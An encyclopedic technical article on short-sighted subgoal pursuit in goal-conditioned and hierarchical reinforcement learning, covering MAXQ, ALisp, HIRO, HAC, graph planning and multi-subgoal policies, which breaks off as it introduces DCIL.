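# Short-sighted subgoal pursuit in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning: how reaching one goal can block the next

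## Goals, subgoals and the states that satisfy them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program that controls a robot or a simulated body, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, one agent learns to reach many different goals, and it receives the current goal as an input along with its observations. Distant goals are hard to learn this way, so designers often break the route into subgoals and give them to the agent one at a time.

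An agent that has learned only to reach its current subgoal may get there facing a wall, moving too fast or off balance, and the next subgoal may then be out of reach. This weakness appears in the early theory of hierarchical reinforcement learning, the study of agents that solve a task in parts, and researchers were still measuring it on robots in 2026.

### States, rewards and values

The usual model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at every step. "Markov" means the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A moving car's position alone is not a Markov state, because where the car goes next also depends on which way it points. A policy is a rule for choosing an action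 in each state.

An episode is one run of the task. It ends when time runs out or when the agent enters a terminal state, after which it earns no more reward. In many walking tasks, a fall is terminal. Reaching the goal also ends the episode in some tasks, such as finding the exit of a maze. In other tasks the agent has to keep going after it reaches the goal. For example, a cart that balances a pole has to stay at its target and keep the pole up.

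The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, set it to 0.98. At that setting the present worth of a single reward of 1 is

- 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 if the reward arrives after 10 steps,
- 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 if it arrives after 100 steps.

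Discounting therefore favours speed, since the same reward is worth more the sooner it comes.

The agent has to estimate what an action will be worth in the long run. Actor-critic methods do this with two neural networks. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The actor is the policy, and training shifts it towards actions with high Q-values. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, training pulls the critic's estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the actor would choose in s′, or towards r alone if s′ is terminal. Each update needs only one stored step, so the agent can keep a buffer of past experience and learn from it repeatedly, even from steps it took under an older policy.

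### Goals as partial descriptions

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single value function that takes both a state and a goal as input, and showed that it could generalise to unseen goals. A goal-conditioned policy has the same two inputs. The critic becomes Q(s, a, g), the expected return from taking action a in state s while the agent pursues goal g.

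A map φ takes each state to the goal it achieves, often by keeping only a few of the state's coordinates. The set S(g) contains all states that satisfy goal g. The sparse reward is 1 when the next state lies in S(g) and 0 otherwise. Some designs instead give −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, which also favours a quick arrival.

S(g) can be large. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a state with two coordinates, x and y, and a goal that fixes only x, so that every point on a vertical line satisfies it. The goals in their experiments with a simulated robot arm also fix only part of the state. The state includes the angles and velocities of all the joints, and the position, rotation and velocity of each object. The goal is three numbers that give the desired position of one object, with some tolerance. It does not constrain the arm's posture at the moment of success.

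### Why distant goals need a planner

A sparse reward is easier to design than a more detailed one, but an agent that never reaches its goal receives the same reward at every step and has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues show that this can prevent learning even in a simple task. The agent starts with a random string of n bits and flips one bit per action to try to reach another random string. A standard learning algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits, or about eight thousand possible strings.

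Their remedy, hindsight relabelling, takes a stored step, replaces the goal the agent was pursuing with one it achieved later in the episode, and recomputes the reward. For example, a hockey shot that misses to the right would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The substitution is legitimate because the goal affects which action the agent picks but not what that action does to the world. With relabelling, the same algorithm handled 50 bits. On three robot-arm tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up and placing a box), the actor-critic learner solved none without relabelling and all of them almost perfectly with it. The most useful substitute goals came from later states in the same episode.

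Relabelling makes rewards plentiful, but distant goals remain hard to reach. In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) tested an agent with relabelling and no subgoals in five simulated environments. The agent was reliable in the one where the farthest goal was about 40 steps away. In the other four, where the farthest goals were more than 100 steps away, it often reached near goals and failed to reach distant ones.

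Discounting is part of the reason. If an action wastes one step on the way to a terminal goal d steps away, the loss in value is γᵈ(1 − γ). At γ = 0.98, that is about 0.016 for a goal 10 steps away and 0.003 for one 100 steps away. The critic has to distinguish good actions from bad ones by differences of that size, and its errors can easily be larger. Errors also build up because the critic learns each estimate from the next one along the route.

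Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that training on far goals can also make an agent worse at reaching near ones. They trained policies from fixed datasets, varied how far ahead the relabelled goals lay, and tested every policy on nearby subgoals from an ideal planner. Policies that only imitated the data got much worse as the training goals moved farther away, while those that also used a learned value function declined less. This happens because a far goal carries little information about the next action. For example, a robot can put three objects in place in six different orders, and the final arrangement does not reveal which object it moved first.

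*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports that success fell steadily with distance for all the methods it compared, but that goals of similar geometric difficulty could still produce very different patterns of behaviour.

A policy that is good at reaching near goals but poor at reaching far ones can be given a series of near goals instead. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) built a graph of states the agent had already visited, used the learned value function to estimate the number of steps between them, and ran a shortest-path search to find a chain of waypoints. In two simple navigation tasks, the policy failed to reach distant goals on its own, but with no further training it reached goals over 100 steps away when given the waypoints one by one.

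The planner supplies the subgoals. *A tale of two goals* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the planner takes the present state and the final goal and returns a sequence of goals. The policy receives only the first of these, the current goal. When the agent reaches it, the planner computes a new sequence from the agent's new state, and the policy receives the next goal.

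An agent can also cover long distances without a planner. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) presents a method without a hierarchy that builds the values of long routes from those of shorter ones. It beats hierarchical methods on several long-horizon tasks. Hierarchical methods still do better at manipulating cubes, even though those tasks are shorter, so the advantage of subgoals evidently depends on more than the length of the route.

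### One position, many headings

One of the test environments in *A tale of two goals* is a car in a maze of corridors. The car's state is its position and heading. It always moves forward at a fixed speed, and the agent controls only how it turns. If it hits a wall, it stays stuck until the episode ends. A goal is a position, and the car reaches it by coming within 0.1 of that point.

The goal does not specify the car's heading, so the car satisfies it by entering the small disc whether it is pointing down the corridor or straight at a wall. These are two configurations of the same goal. A configuration is the full state in which the agent reaches the goal, including everything the goal leaves unspecified. The sparse reward is 1 in both cases, but the two configurations are very different for the rest of the journey because this car cannot stop or reverse.

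The chaining problem is that an agent can reach a goal in a state from which it can reach the next goals only poorly or not at all. This can happen even when each goal is reachable on its own and the planner's route is sound, because the failure comes from how the agent reaches the earlier goal.

Discounting can make matters worse by favouring an arrival that blocks the next goal. Suppose the car can reach its current goal in 20 steps with its nose to the wall, or swing wide and reach it in 23 steps pointing down the corridor, with the next goal 20 steps further on. At γ = 0.98, if only the current goal counts, the direct route is worth 0.67 and the wide one 0.63. An objective that gives no value to what follows the current goal is called myopic, and here it favours the direct route. Adding the reward for the next goal raises the value of the wide route to 1.05, while the direct one stays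 at 0.67.

Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, describes the same contrast in general terms. Two ways of finishing the current goal may earn the same reward at that moment, but the first puts the agent within easy reach of further rewarding goals and the second leaves it stuck. A value function that stops at the end of each goal may assign them equal value, whereas one that adds the value of the state in which the agent chooses its next goal gives the first a higher value.

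A better objective is of limited use if the policy's input doesn't include the goal after the current one. A car should enter a junction differently for a left turn than for a right turn, but a policy whose only goal input is the junction has no information about which turn comes next. Serris and colleagues therefore also train an agent that receives the next two goals as input.

Frequent replanning solves part of the problem. Many graph-based planners measure the length of each leg from a particular stored state, which assumes that the agent will be in that state when it starts the leg. Replanning from the agent's actual state corrects this error if the agent can still reach the goal, but it can't help a car that is already stuck against the wall.

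### Why not make every goal a complete state?

If each subgoal specified the heading as well as the position, the policy would only have to reach the specified state. The planner would have to solve the chaining problem by choosing states that can each be reached from the one before. Some methods work this way. For instance, *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals* (Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev, 2021) treats every state as a potential goal.

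Complete states are hard to reach. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) measured how the extra requirements affect performance in simulated manipulation tasks where success depends only on the objects, not on the robot's posture. Averaged over five learning methods, agents trained on complete-state goals succeeded 24.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for agents trained on goals containing only the task-relevant coordinates and 55.0% for agents trained on goals with a mask marking which coordinates counted. In a maze where the state had no irrelevant coordinates, all three approaches succeeded about 47% of the time, which suggests that the irrelevant coordinates caused the gap in the manipulation tasks.

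An experiment with a simulated four-legged "ant" suggests the same. HIRO, a two-level method, sets subgoals that cover the ant's joint angles as well as its location, but location dominates the reward because its values span a much wider range. In *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration*, Gehring and colleagues (2021) rescaled the reward so that every coordinate counted equally, and the ant then reached only the nearest of three test goals. Serris and colleagues infer that such agents often learn to reach positions and ignore the rest of the requested state. If so, the goals are partial in practice even when they nominally specify the full state, and the chaining problem returns.

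Complete states are also awkward for people to specify as goals. The state of the simulated humanoid in *A tale of two goals* has 348 numbers, including joint velocities and the forces on each body part, and a user who wants the robot to walk across a room has no preference about most of them. *METATRON* (2026), a controller for humanoid robots, therefore accepts partial requests. A user can specify a location on the ground without giving the body's height, or where a hand should be at a given time without specifying the other limbs.

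## Leaving a room by the wrong door: the problem in early hierarchical theory

Well before researchers trained neural networks to reach many goals, they encountered the chaining problem in grid worlds small enough to count the moves by hand. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) uses one such world to distinguish two kinds of optimality.

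In MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks, and an algorithm learns a policy for each one. Each subtask has a condition that ends it and a list of actions, which can be single moves or further subtasks. In Dietterich's main test, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid has to pick up a passenger from one of four marked squares and deliver them to one of the four. The whole task calls the subtasks Get and Put, which both call Navigate(t) to drive the taxi to marked square t. Navigate(t) is in effect a small goal-conditioned policy.

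### Two doors

In the room example, a robot starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. Two doorways connect the rooms. The robot can move north, south or east, and it receives a reward of -1 for each move. The programmer defines a subtask Exit, which ends as soon as the robot leaves the left room, and a subtask GotoGoal, which ends when the robot reaches the goal. The goal is 2 moves from the square just beyond the upper doorway and 6 moves from the one just beyond the lower doorway.

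Suppose the robot starts 3 moves from the lower exit and 5 from the upper one. The shortest way to complete Exit is through the lower door, but the whole trip then takes 3 + 6 = 9 moves, compared with 5 + 2 = 7 through the upper door. The nearest door is the wrong choice whenever the upper exit is farther away than the lower one by fewer than 4 moves. GotoGoal works perfectly from either door, so the 2 extra moves come entirely from where the robot completes Exit.

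A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. Taking the nearest door is recursively optimal, but it earns less total reward than always taking the upper door, which is hierarchically optimal. Always taking the upper door is not recursively optimal, because from some squares it is the longer way out of the room.

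Even a hierarchically optimal policy may not be the best possible one. In a variant of the taxi task, the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3 once the taxi has moved one square from the pick-up point. If the taxi has to finish driving to the old destination before it can choose a new subtask, it responds slowly, and a learner without a hierarchy eventually does better.

According to Dietterich, earlier researchers had not noticed the problem with recursive optimality because they had worked with subtasks that had a single terminal state, so no subtask could end in the wrong state.

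### What the subtask leaves out

MAXQ splits the value of an action into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the current subtask, s is the state and a is the action or further subtask that i calls. V(a, s) is the expected reward while a runs. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the expected reward from the end of a to the end of i.

Dietterich works through a case in which the taxi is one square south of its passenger. Each action costs 1 and a delivery earns 20. The best plan takes 10 actions (one move, the pick-up, seven moves and the drop-off), so the state is worth 10. MAXQ builds this number from four parts:

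- −1 for the move north
- 0 to complete Navigate, which ends with that move
- −1 to complete Get, which still needs the pick-up
- 12 to complete the whole task, which is 20 less the remaining 8 actions

The sum includes everything that happens after Get. But MAXQ stores the 12 at the top of the hierarchy, where it affects which subtask runs. A choice inside a subtask uses only the values up to the end of that subtask. In the room example, the top level can learn correctly that 6 more moves will follow an exit through the lower door, but this has no effect on which door the robot takes.

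If all exits count equally, recursive optimality gives each subtask a myopic objective. The objective excludes any value that comes after the subtask ends, just as if the exit were a terminal state. Later researchers controlled this cutoff with discounts that depend on the transition.

### Putting a price on each exit

Dietterich's remedy is the pseudo-reward, a number that the learner adds when a subtask ends and that can differ between exit states. With pseudo-rewards of −2 for the upper exit and −6 for the lower one, the robot in the example compares −5 − 2 = −7 with −3 − 6 = −9 and takes the upper door. The recursively optimal policy is then also hierarchically optimal. The algorithm keeps two completion functions for each subtask: one that includes the pseudo-rewards and guides choices inside the subtask, and one that contains only real rewards and supplies the estimates that the parent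 task uses.

To choose the pseudo-rewards correctly, the programmer has to guess the value of every exit state under the best overall policy, and learning those values is a large part of the original problem. In his experiments, Dietterich used a simpler rule, giving 0 to any ending that achieved the subtask's goal and a fixed penalty, such as −100, to any other. This worked well on his tasks, but it gives all successful exits the same pseudo-reward, so it wouldn't change the robot's choice of door.

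A bad guess can also do serious harm. Dietterich imagines a penalty of L on the square just inside the upper doorway, which makes the lower door the better choice. If the programmer has assigned a pseudo-reward of −10L to the lower exit, the robot still goes through the upper door and incurs the penalty, however large L is. A careless definition of success causes a different failure. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right-hand room counts leaving that room as success. From most squares a doorway is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back and forth between the rooms forever.

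An algorithm can also learn the exit values. Dietterich credits Dean and Lin with a 1995 method that starts with guesses for these values, solves the subtasks, recomputes the value of each exit from the overall solution, and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the problem repeatedly isn't always faster than solving it once without a hierarchy. Another approach prepares several policies for each subtask to suit different exit values. Lane and Kaelbling (2001) point out that such exact methods may need a number of policies that grows exponentially with the number of exit states. They gave up optimality instead, while acknowledging that ignoring one subgoal while pursuing another can do harm.

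### A third term for what follows

In *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell (2002) aimed directly for hierarchical optimality. Their language, ALisp, extends Lisp so that a programmer can write part of a policy and leave some choices open. For example, a taxi program can require a pick-up before each drop-off and let the agent learn which passenger to serve and which way to drive.

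Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, set the ALisp value function beside the MAXQ one. ALisp has three terms:

Q = Qᵣ + Q꜀ + Qₑ

Qᵣ is the reward during the chosen action and Q꜀ the reward from then until the current subtask ends, as in MAXQ. Qₑ is the reward after the subtask ends. For the robot 3 moves from the lower exit and 5 from the upper one, the terms are:

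| First move towards | Qᵣ: this move | Q꜀: rest of Exit | Qₑ: after Exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower door | −1 | −2 | −6 | −9 |
| Upper door | −1 | −4 | −2 | −7 |

Without Qₑ the lower door wins by −3 to −5. With it, the upper door wins, and nobody has had to guess a pseudo-reward.

The extra term, Qₑ, can be hard to learn. When a taxi is driving to a pick-up, Qₑ covers delivering that passenger and serving every later one, so it may depend on nearly every variable in the problem. The agent may need much more experience to estimate it.

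Qₑ doesn't affect which choice inside a subtask is best if the subtask can end in only one state, because Qₑ is then the same for every choice. On the basic taxi grid, for example, driving to a given square always leaves the taxi on that square with everything else unchanged. Marthi and colleagues note that adding a fuel gauge breaks this condition, since different routes then leave different amounts in the tank. A goal that specifies position but not fuel leaves part of the final state open, as does one that specifies position but not heading.

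Their own method learns the probability of each exit state and combines these probabilities with the parent task's values, so it doesn't have to learn Qₑ separately. The calculation needs only the variables that the subtask can influence and that affect the parent's values. In their example, a taxi driver who owns shares can ignore the stock market when deciding where to turn.

They compared this method with the ALisp learner and a recursively optimal one on a 6-by-6 grid with two passengers. The recursively optimal learner settled on a slightly worse policy than the other two because it too readily took generous passengers to remote places, counting the fare but not the poor position the taxi ended up in.

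### The case for ignoring context

Dietterich preferred recursive optimality even though he knew it could produce a worse overall policy. If both doors have a pseudo-reward of zero, the policy for leaving the left room doesn't depend on where the goal is. The robot can learn it once and reuse it when the goal moves, although it may be suboptimal for a given goal location. A hierarchically optimal policy has to use the upper door for some goals and the lower door for others, so it needs the goal's location as an input. The options framework also isolates subtasks from their context, but does so by having the programmer supply a complete policy for each subtask.

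A subtask that ignores its context also needs fewer variables. Navigate can disregard where the passenger is and where they want to go, which reduces its completion function from 8,000 stored values to 400. For the whole taxi task, Dietterich counts:

- 3,000 values for a learner without a hierarchy
- 14,000 for MAXQ if every subtask uses the full state
- 632 for MAXQ if each subtask drops the variables it doesn't need

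Reducing the state also sped up learning. In the variant with the changeable passenger, MAXQ with the reduced state reached the best hierarchical performance after about 40,000 steps, roughly half as many as the non-hierarchical learner needed to reach the same level. With the full state, MAXQ converged more slowly than the non-hierarchical learner.

But the taxi is a favourable case because each drive has only one successful ending, so the agent loses little or nothing by ignoring what comes next. Dietterich also tested MAXQ in a large maze of hallways and intersections with obstacles, where a subtask could end in many places and almost no variable was irrelevant. There MAXQ needed 52,043 values, while the learner without a hierarchy needed fewer than 16,704, though MAXQ still learned about ten times faster. Dietterich also wrote a policy by hand that used information about the wider context,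 and he judged it "surely better" than the best recursively optimal policy.

Dietterich concluded that a designer has to choose between hierarchical optimality and the safe removal of variables from subtasks. Andre and Russell showed that the choice is less strict, because ALisp could drop many variables and remain hierarchically optimal. On two variants of the taxi task, their agents learned better policies faster and transferred skills from one problem to another. But in *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning*, Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes (2008) objected that the value-after-exit term still severely limits which variables a subtask can drop, and that this can make learning slower than in MAXQ.

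### Costly exits and fatal ones

In Dietterich's room, a robot that leaves by the wrong door takes a couple of extra moves but still reaches the goal. Schultink and colleagues added fuel and one-way doors, which make the mistake much worse. The vehicle starts with 5 units of fuel, uses one per move, and can refuel only in the left room. Each move subtracts 1 from the score, or 11 if the tank is empty, and reaching the goal adds 10. The recursively optimal policy leaves by the lower door without refuelling and scores −50, which corresponds to ten moves with the last five on an empty tank. The hierarchically optimal policy refuels, leaves by the upper door and scores 3.

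Their remedy is for the parent task to reward a subtask for ending in a better state. The system learns these rewards, so a programmer doesn't have to guess them. They don't prove that this leads to hierarchical optimality, though it worked in their experiments. It also can't work if the subtask's policy ignores the fuel level, because the policy then can't distinguish a full tank from an empty one.

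This vehicle can still reach the goal on an empty tank, but a fatal exit makes the rest of the task impossible. In Dietterich's taxi example, the trial ends with a penalty of 20 if the taxi runs out of fuel before the delivery. His theory for undiscounted tasks allows such an ending, but it assumes that every deterministic policy has some chance of reaching a terminal state from any starting point. This excludes traps in which the agent stays stuck and the episode never ends.

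Marthi and colleagues show why fatal mistakes are harder to handle inside a subtask. In one of their examples, the taxi must choose between a stingy passenger on the plain and a generous one in the mountains, and it can fall off a cliff, which brings a large penalty and ends the episode. If both trips were safe, the agent could ignore any later reward that was the same for either passenger. But since a fall would lose all later reward, the agent has to take all of it into account. A car stuck against a wall likewise loses every goal left on its route, so it loses more from a bad arrival when the remaining goals are worth more.

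## The ant maze: where pursuing one subgoal at a time works

In AntMaze, a standard test for agents that follow subgoals, reaching one subgoal in a bad state rarely prevents the agent from reaching the next. A simulated four-legged robot, the ant, has to walk through a maze to a target location by applying torques to its joints. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used a U-shaped corridor 8 units wide. The target is 16 units from the start in a straight line, but the walking route is about 48 units long. The reward at each step is minus the straight-line distance to the target, so an agent that only tries to reduce this distance walks into a wall. A learner without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

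Serris and colleagues attribute the success on AntMaze of policies that pursue one subgoal at a time to the ant's stable body. The ant can usually set off in any direction from a waypoint, whatever its posture, whereas a humanoid that reaches the right spot may be too unbalanced to do so.

### Why the policy receives one subgoal

In the usual design, each training step uses a single fixed goal, and goals change only when the agent acts under the planner. The policy therefore only has to learn short trips, where its value estimates are most accurate, and it can learn them from experience gathered anywhere in the maze. It also works with any planner, because its inputs don't include the route.

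The drawback is that the objective is short-sighted, because the goal never changes within the critic's training data. Some other part of the system has to compensate when the agent reaches one subgoal in a state that makes the next harder to reach.

### HIRO: subgoals that include the body

Nachum and colleagues called their two-level method HIRO. Its higher-level policy sets a new subgoal at fixed intervals. The subgoal is a desired change in 15 numbers that describe the torso's position and orientation and the joint angles, but not their velocities. At each step the lower-level policy receives the reward

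r = −‖s + g − s′‖

where s is the present state, g the desired change and s′ the next state. The closer the ant gets to s + g, the smaller the penalty.

After each step, HIRO adjusts g so that the target stays in the same place, and the critic's update uses this target. The lower level's objective is therefore myopic, because the critic estimates the return as if the subgoal would never change, although a new one soon replaces it.

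HIRO deals with the chaining problem by using more detailed subgoals. The higher-level policy can specify which way the torso points and how the legs bend, so it can in principle make the ant arrive in a pose that suits the next stretch. It learns which subgoals work from the task reward. In the Ant Push task, walking straight ahead pushes a movable block until it closes off the path, so the ant has to go round the block and push it aside. HIRO reached the target in 92% of trials there and in 99% of trials in the maze. It succeeded in 66% of trials in a third task, where the ant has to push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it.

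The two levels also adapt to each other. When Nachum and colleagues trained the lower level first and then froze it, performance on the harder navigation tasks fell. They explain that different stages of these tasks need different low-level behaviour.

However, a trial counted as a success if the ant finished within 5 units of the target, whatever its posture, and a fall did not end the episode.

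HIRO's reward also does little to enforce the requested posture. A subgoal can change the ant's location by up to 10 units in each horizontal direction, but its height by only 0.5, each orientation coordinate by 1 and each joint angle by 0.3 or 0.5. An ant 10 units from the requested location receives a penalty of 10. If its height, orientation and joint angles are also off by these maximum amounts, the penalty rises only to about 10.3.

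This imbalance explains why rescaling the reward hurt HIRO in the experiment from *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* described earlier. The same paper repeated the test on a later version of HIRO that learns its own representation of goals. Restricting that representation's inputs to the same 15 coordinates did no harm, but when those coordinates were rescaled, the ant reached none of the test goals. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also found that HIRO needs the robot's true position and performed poorly with only simulated range-sensor readings.

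HIRO has a 99% success rate in the maze, even though its subgoals work largely as position goals. This suggests that the ant doesn't need a particular posture at each waypoint, rather than that HIRO controls the posture.

### HAC: subgoals within reach

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) takes a different approach, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC). Each upper level chooses a complete state, including joint velocities, as a subgoal, and the level below has at most H actions to reach it. HAC sets the discount factor to zero on the step where the lower level reaches its subgoal. This makes the subgoal a terminal state for that level's critic, so this objective is myopic too.

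The upper levels have to learn while the lower ones are still changing. HAC handles this with a form of hindsight relabelling. If the ant misses its subgoal, the upper level learns from the attempt as if it had chosen the state the ant reached. Relabelling alone gives the upper level no experience of subgoals that are too far away, so it can greatly overestimate their values.

HAC therefore tests about 30% of its subgoals. During a test, the lower level acts without the random noise it normally adds for exploration. If it still misses the subgoal, the upper level receives a reward of −H. With H = 10, that is −10, compared with −1 for a subgoal that the ant reaches on the way to the final goal.

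These tests start from whatever state the ant is in. If an awkward posture makes the next subgoal unreachable, the upper level learns to choose a different subgoal from that posture. HAC thus handles the chaining problem by restricting its plans to subgoals the lower level can reach.

Performance was worse when the restriction was either looser or stricter. Without tests, the upper levels learned to set subgoals that the lower levels couldn't reach in time. Levy and colleagues suggest that penalising every miss, including those that exploration noise may have caused, led the upper levels to choose subgoals that were too close, which made the sequences longer and slower to learn.

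A two-level HAC agent outperformed HIRO at balancing a pendulum, reaching with a robot arm and walking the ant to a target. *Mapping State Space using Landmarks for Universal Goal Reaching* (2019) tested both methods in a larger ant maze, where neither reached the goal within two million steps when the reward was sparse. The paper's method, which plans over a graph of stored states, reached it very early in training.

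### Searching over stored states

A graph planner doesn't have to learn a higher-level policy. The waypoint search by Eysenbach and colleagues discards links between stored states if their estimated length exceeds a maximum. If even one link between distant states were wrongly estimated as short, the search would route paths through it. To reduce this risk, the planner combines estimates from several value networks. It searches again at every step from the agent's current state.

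Their experiments couldn't reveal a chaining problem. In the two simple navigation tasks, the agent's state is just its position, so a position goal specifies the complete state. In a third task, the agent moves north, south, east or west through simulated houses and receives a panoramic image, so it can't arrive facing the wrong way. It reached goals up to 20 steps away about 90% of the time.

The ant can reach a position in many postures, so the planned distances may be wrong for the one it arrives in. Frequent replanning is enough to handle this, because the ant can continue from almost any posture.

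### When two arrivals are not equivalent

Bonnavaud and colleagues (2024) also combined a trained goal-conditioned policy with graph planning, and their agent learned AntMaze from little experience. Serris and colleagues point out that the method's efficiency depends on a condition that the paper states openly. If two states s and s′ satisfy the same goal, meaning both are in S(g), the agent can always move between them, and the distance from s to s′ is zero.

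This is approximately true of an ant on its feet, since shifting its legs takes little time compared with the whole trip. It is false for the car in the corridor maze because the car can't turn on the spot. A half-turn moves it sideways by twice its turning radius, so in a narrow corridor it may hit the wall before finishing the turn.

Serris and colleagues also object that a planner that adapts to a myopic policy can use only the routes that policy can follow. A better low-level policy could take other routes, which may be shorter or may be the only way to the final goal.

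In HAC, part of this restriction is temporary, because a subgoal that fails its test early in training may pass once the lower level has improved. But the lower level gets no reward for reaching a subgoal in a state that makes the next one easier to reach. More training doesn't teach it to do this, so some routes may remain unavailable.

A planner can reopen some blocked routes using positions alone. For example, an extra waypoint on the outer side of a corridor can make the car swing wide before a junction and leave it pointing the right way. The planner would have to discover where to put these waypoints, and the corridor would need room for them. Robust skill chaining goes further by moving each goal towards the states that best suit the next skill.

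*A tale of two goals* uses an expert planner that doesn't adapt to the policy's weaknesses. Its experiments show that a myopic policy can fail on a feasible route, but they don't test whether an adaptive planner could compensate by finding another. This limitation matters little in AntMaze, where the ant can follow most routes anyway.

### Aiming at the final goal

An agent that never has to stop at a subgoal can't arrive there badly. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals* uses subgoals only during training. For a state s and a final goal g, a second network proposes a state h roughly halfway between them. It looks for the h that minimises

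max(|V(s, h)|, |V(h, g)|)

where |V| serves as an estimate of distance. The policy then learns to choose actions with high Q-values for g, with a penalty for departing too far from the actions it would choose to reach h. After training, Chane-Sane and colleagues discard the halfway states and the policy heads straight for g. On simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, it outperformed the earlier methods they tested.

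The penalty helps if a good action for reaching h is also good for reaching g, which is a reasonable assumption when h is a complete state on a good route to g. If h were only a position, the penalty could push the car to approach a junction directly when the final goal requires a wide approach. Serris and colleagues make this criticism of PIG, a graph-based method with a similar training term.

Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, instead used subgoals to provide extra reward. Their method first learns two quantities for each pair of neighbouring subgoals: r(g, g′), the discounted reward on the way from g to g′, and Γ(g, g′), the discounted probability of getting there. It then computes the value of each subgoal:

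v(g) = max over g′ of [r(g, g′) + Γ(g, g′) v(g′)]

A similar calculation gives every state near a subgoal an approximate value Φ(s). The agent receives the usual reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This added term is positive when the next state, s′, has a sufficiently higher value than the current state, s.

This addition, called potential-based shaping, speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. Over an episode, the extra rewards add up to

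[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

Every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels if Φ is zero at the end. The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy receives the same total bonus.

The cancellation matters because a subgoal's value can be inaccurate for the state in which the agent arrives. In one test task, a ball rolls around obstacles, and a subgoal is a location that the ball may reach at any velocity. The value v(g) is the same whether the ball arrives slowly or too fast to make the next turn. If the agent could only travel from subgoal to subgoal, such errors would limit its final performance. With shaping, they can mislead the agent early on, but they don't change which policy is best for the original task.

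In a grid of four rooms, a learner with these bonuses found the shortest path much sooner than the same learner without them. Lo and colleagues supplied the subgoals by hand and learned the subgoal models in advance. They found that very poor subgoals could harm performance. Serris and colleagues add that the method has mostly been applied to small tables of states and problems with a few discrete actions, whereas robots need continuous control.

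### Policies with several subgoals

Other recent methods keep the subgoals at test time but give the policy more than one at a time. *Efficient Robotic Policy Learning via Latent Space Backward Planning* pairs a robot planner that works backwards from the final goal with a policy that receives a summary of the whole subgoal sequence. Chen, Huang and Dogar (2026), in *Not Throwing Away My Shot*, trained a policy that predicts two subgoals and uses both to choose its actions. They report higher success rates and more stable performance on manipulation tasks in simulation and in the real world.

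*Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Choi, Lee and Seo, 2026) trains a single network on fixed datasets to generate a series of subgoals, from the farthest to the nearest, and then an action. The network receives the final goal as an input throughout. The paper compares it with HIQL, a hierarchical method whose low-level policy receives one subgoal and not the final goal. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

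| Task | HIQL | Chain-of-Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 96 | 97 |
| Ant, large maze | 91 | 90 |
| Ant, giant maze | 65 | 78 |
| Arranging one cube | 41 | 97 |
| Arranging two cubes | 2 | 54 |
| Arranging three cubes | 2 | 42 |
| Opening, unlocking and placing objects | 38 | 78 |

In the medium and large mazes, the extra subgoals brought no clear gain. Chain-of-Goals did better in the giant maze, but so did OTA, a hierarchical method that improves the value estimates instead of adding subgoals. OTA scored 77% there. The largest gains were in manipulation tasks. Choi and colleagues attribute HIQL's poor result with one cube to its low-level policy losing track of the final goal. A method without a hierarchy scored 99% on that task.

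The network's design also accounts for part of the improvement. Replacing its main component with a Transformer, a more common architecture, reduced success with three cubes from 42% to 2%.

Chain-of-Goals gives the policy more information about the route, but it still trains each action mainly for progress towards the nearest subgoal. It gives a dataset action more weight the more that action raises the estimated value of reaching that subgoal. The subgoals represent complete future states, so an agent that reached them accurately would also arrive in a suitable configuration.

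More subgoals didn't always help. Two worked best in the giant maze, and performance in the large maze fell when the network generated ten. A single subgoal worked best for arranging two cubes and for the task with several kinds of object, although the policy still received both that subgoal and the final goal as inputs.

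## One demonstration cut into goals: rewarding a useful arrival

A policy can learn to prepare for the next goal even when its goals are only positions, if its reward depends on how it arrives. Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2022) built such an agent, DCIL, in *Divide & Conquer Imitation Learning*. DCIL learns a long task from one demonstration. Serris and colleagues later based their training objective on its successor, DCIL-II.

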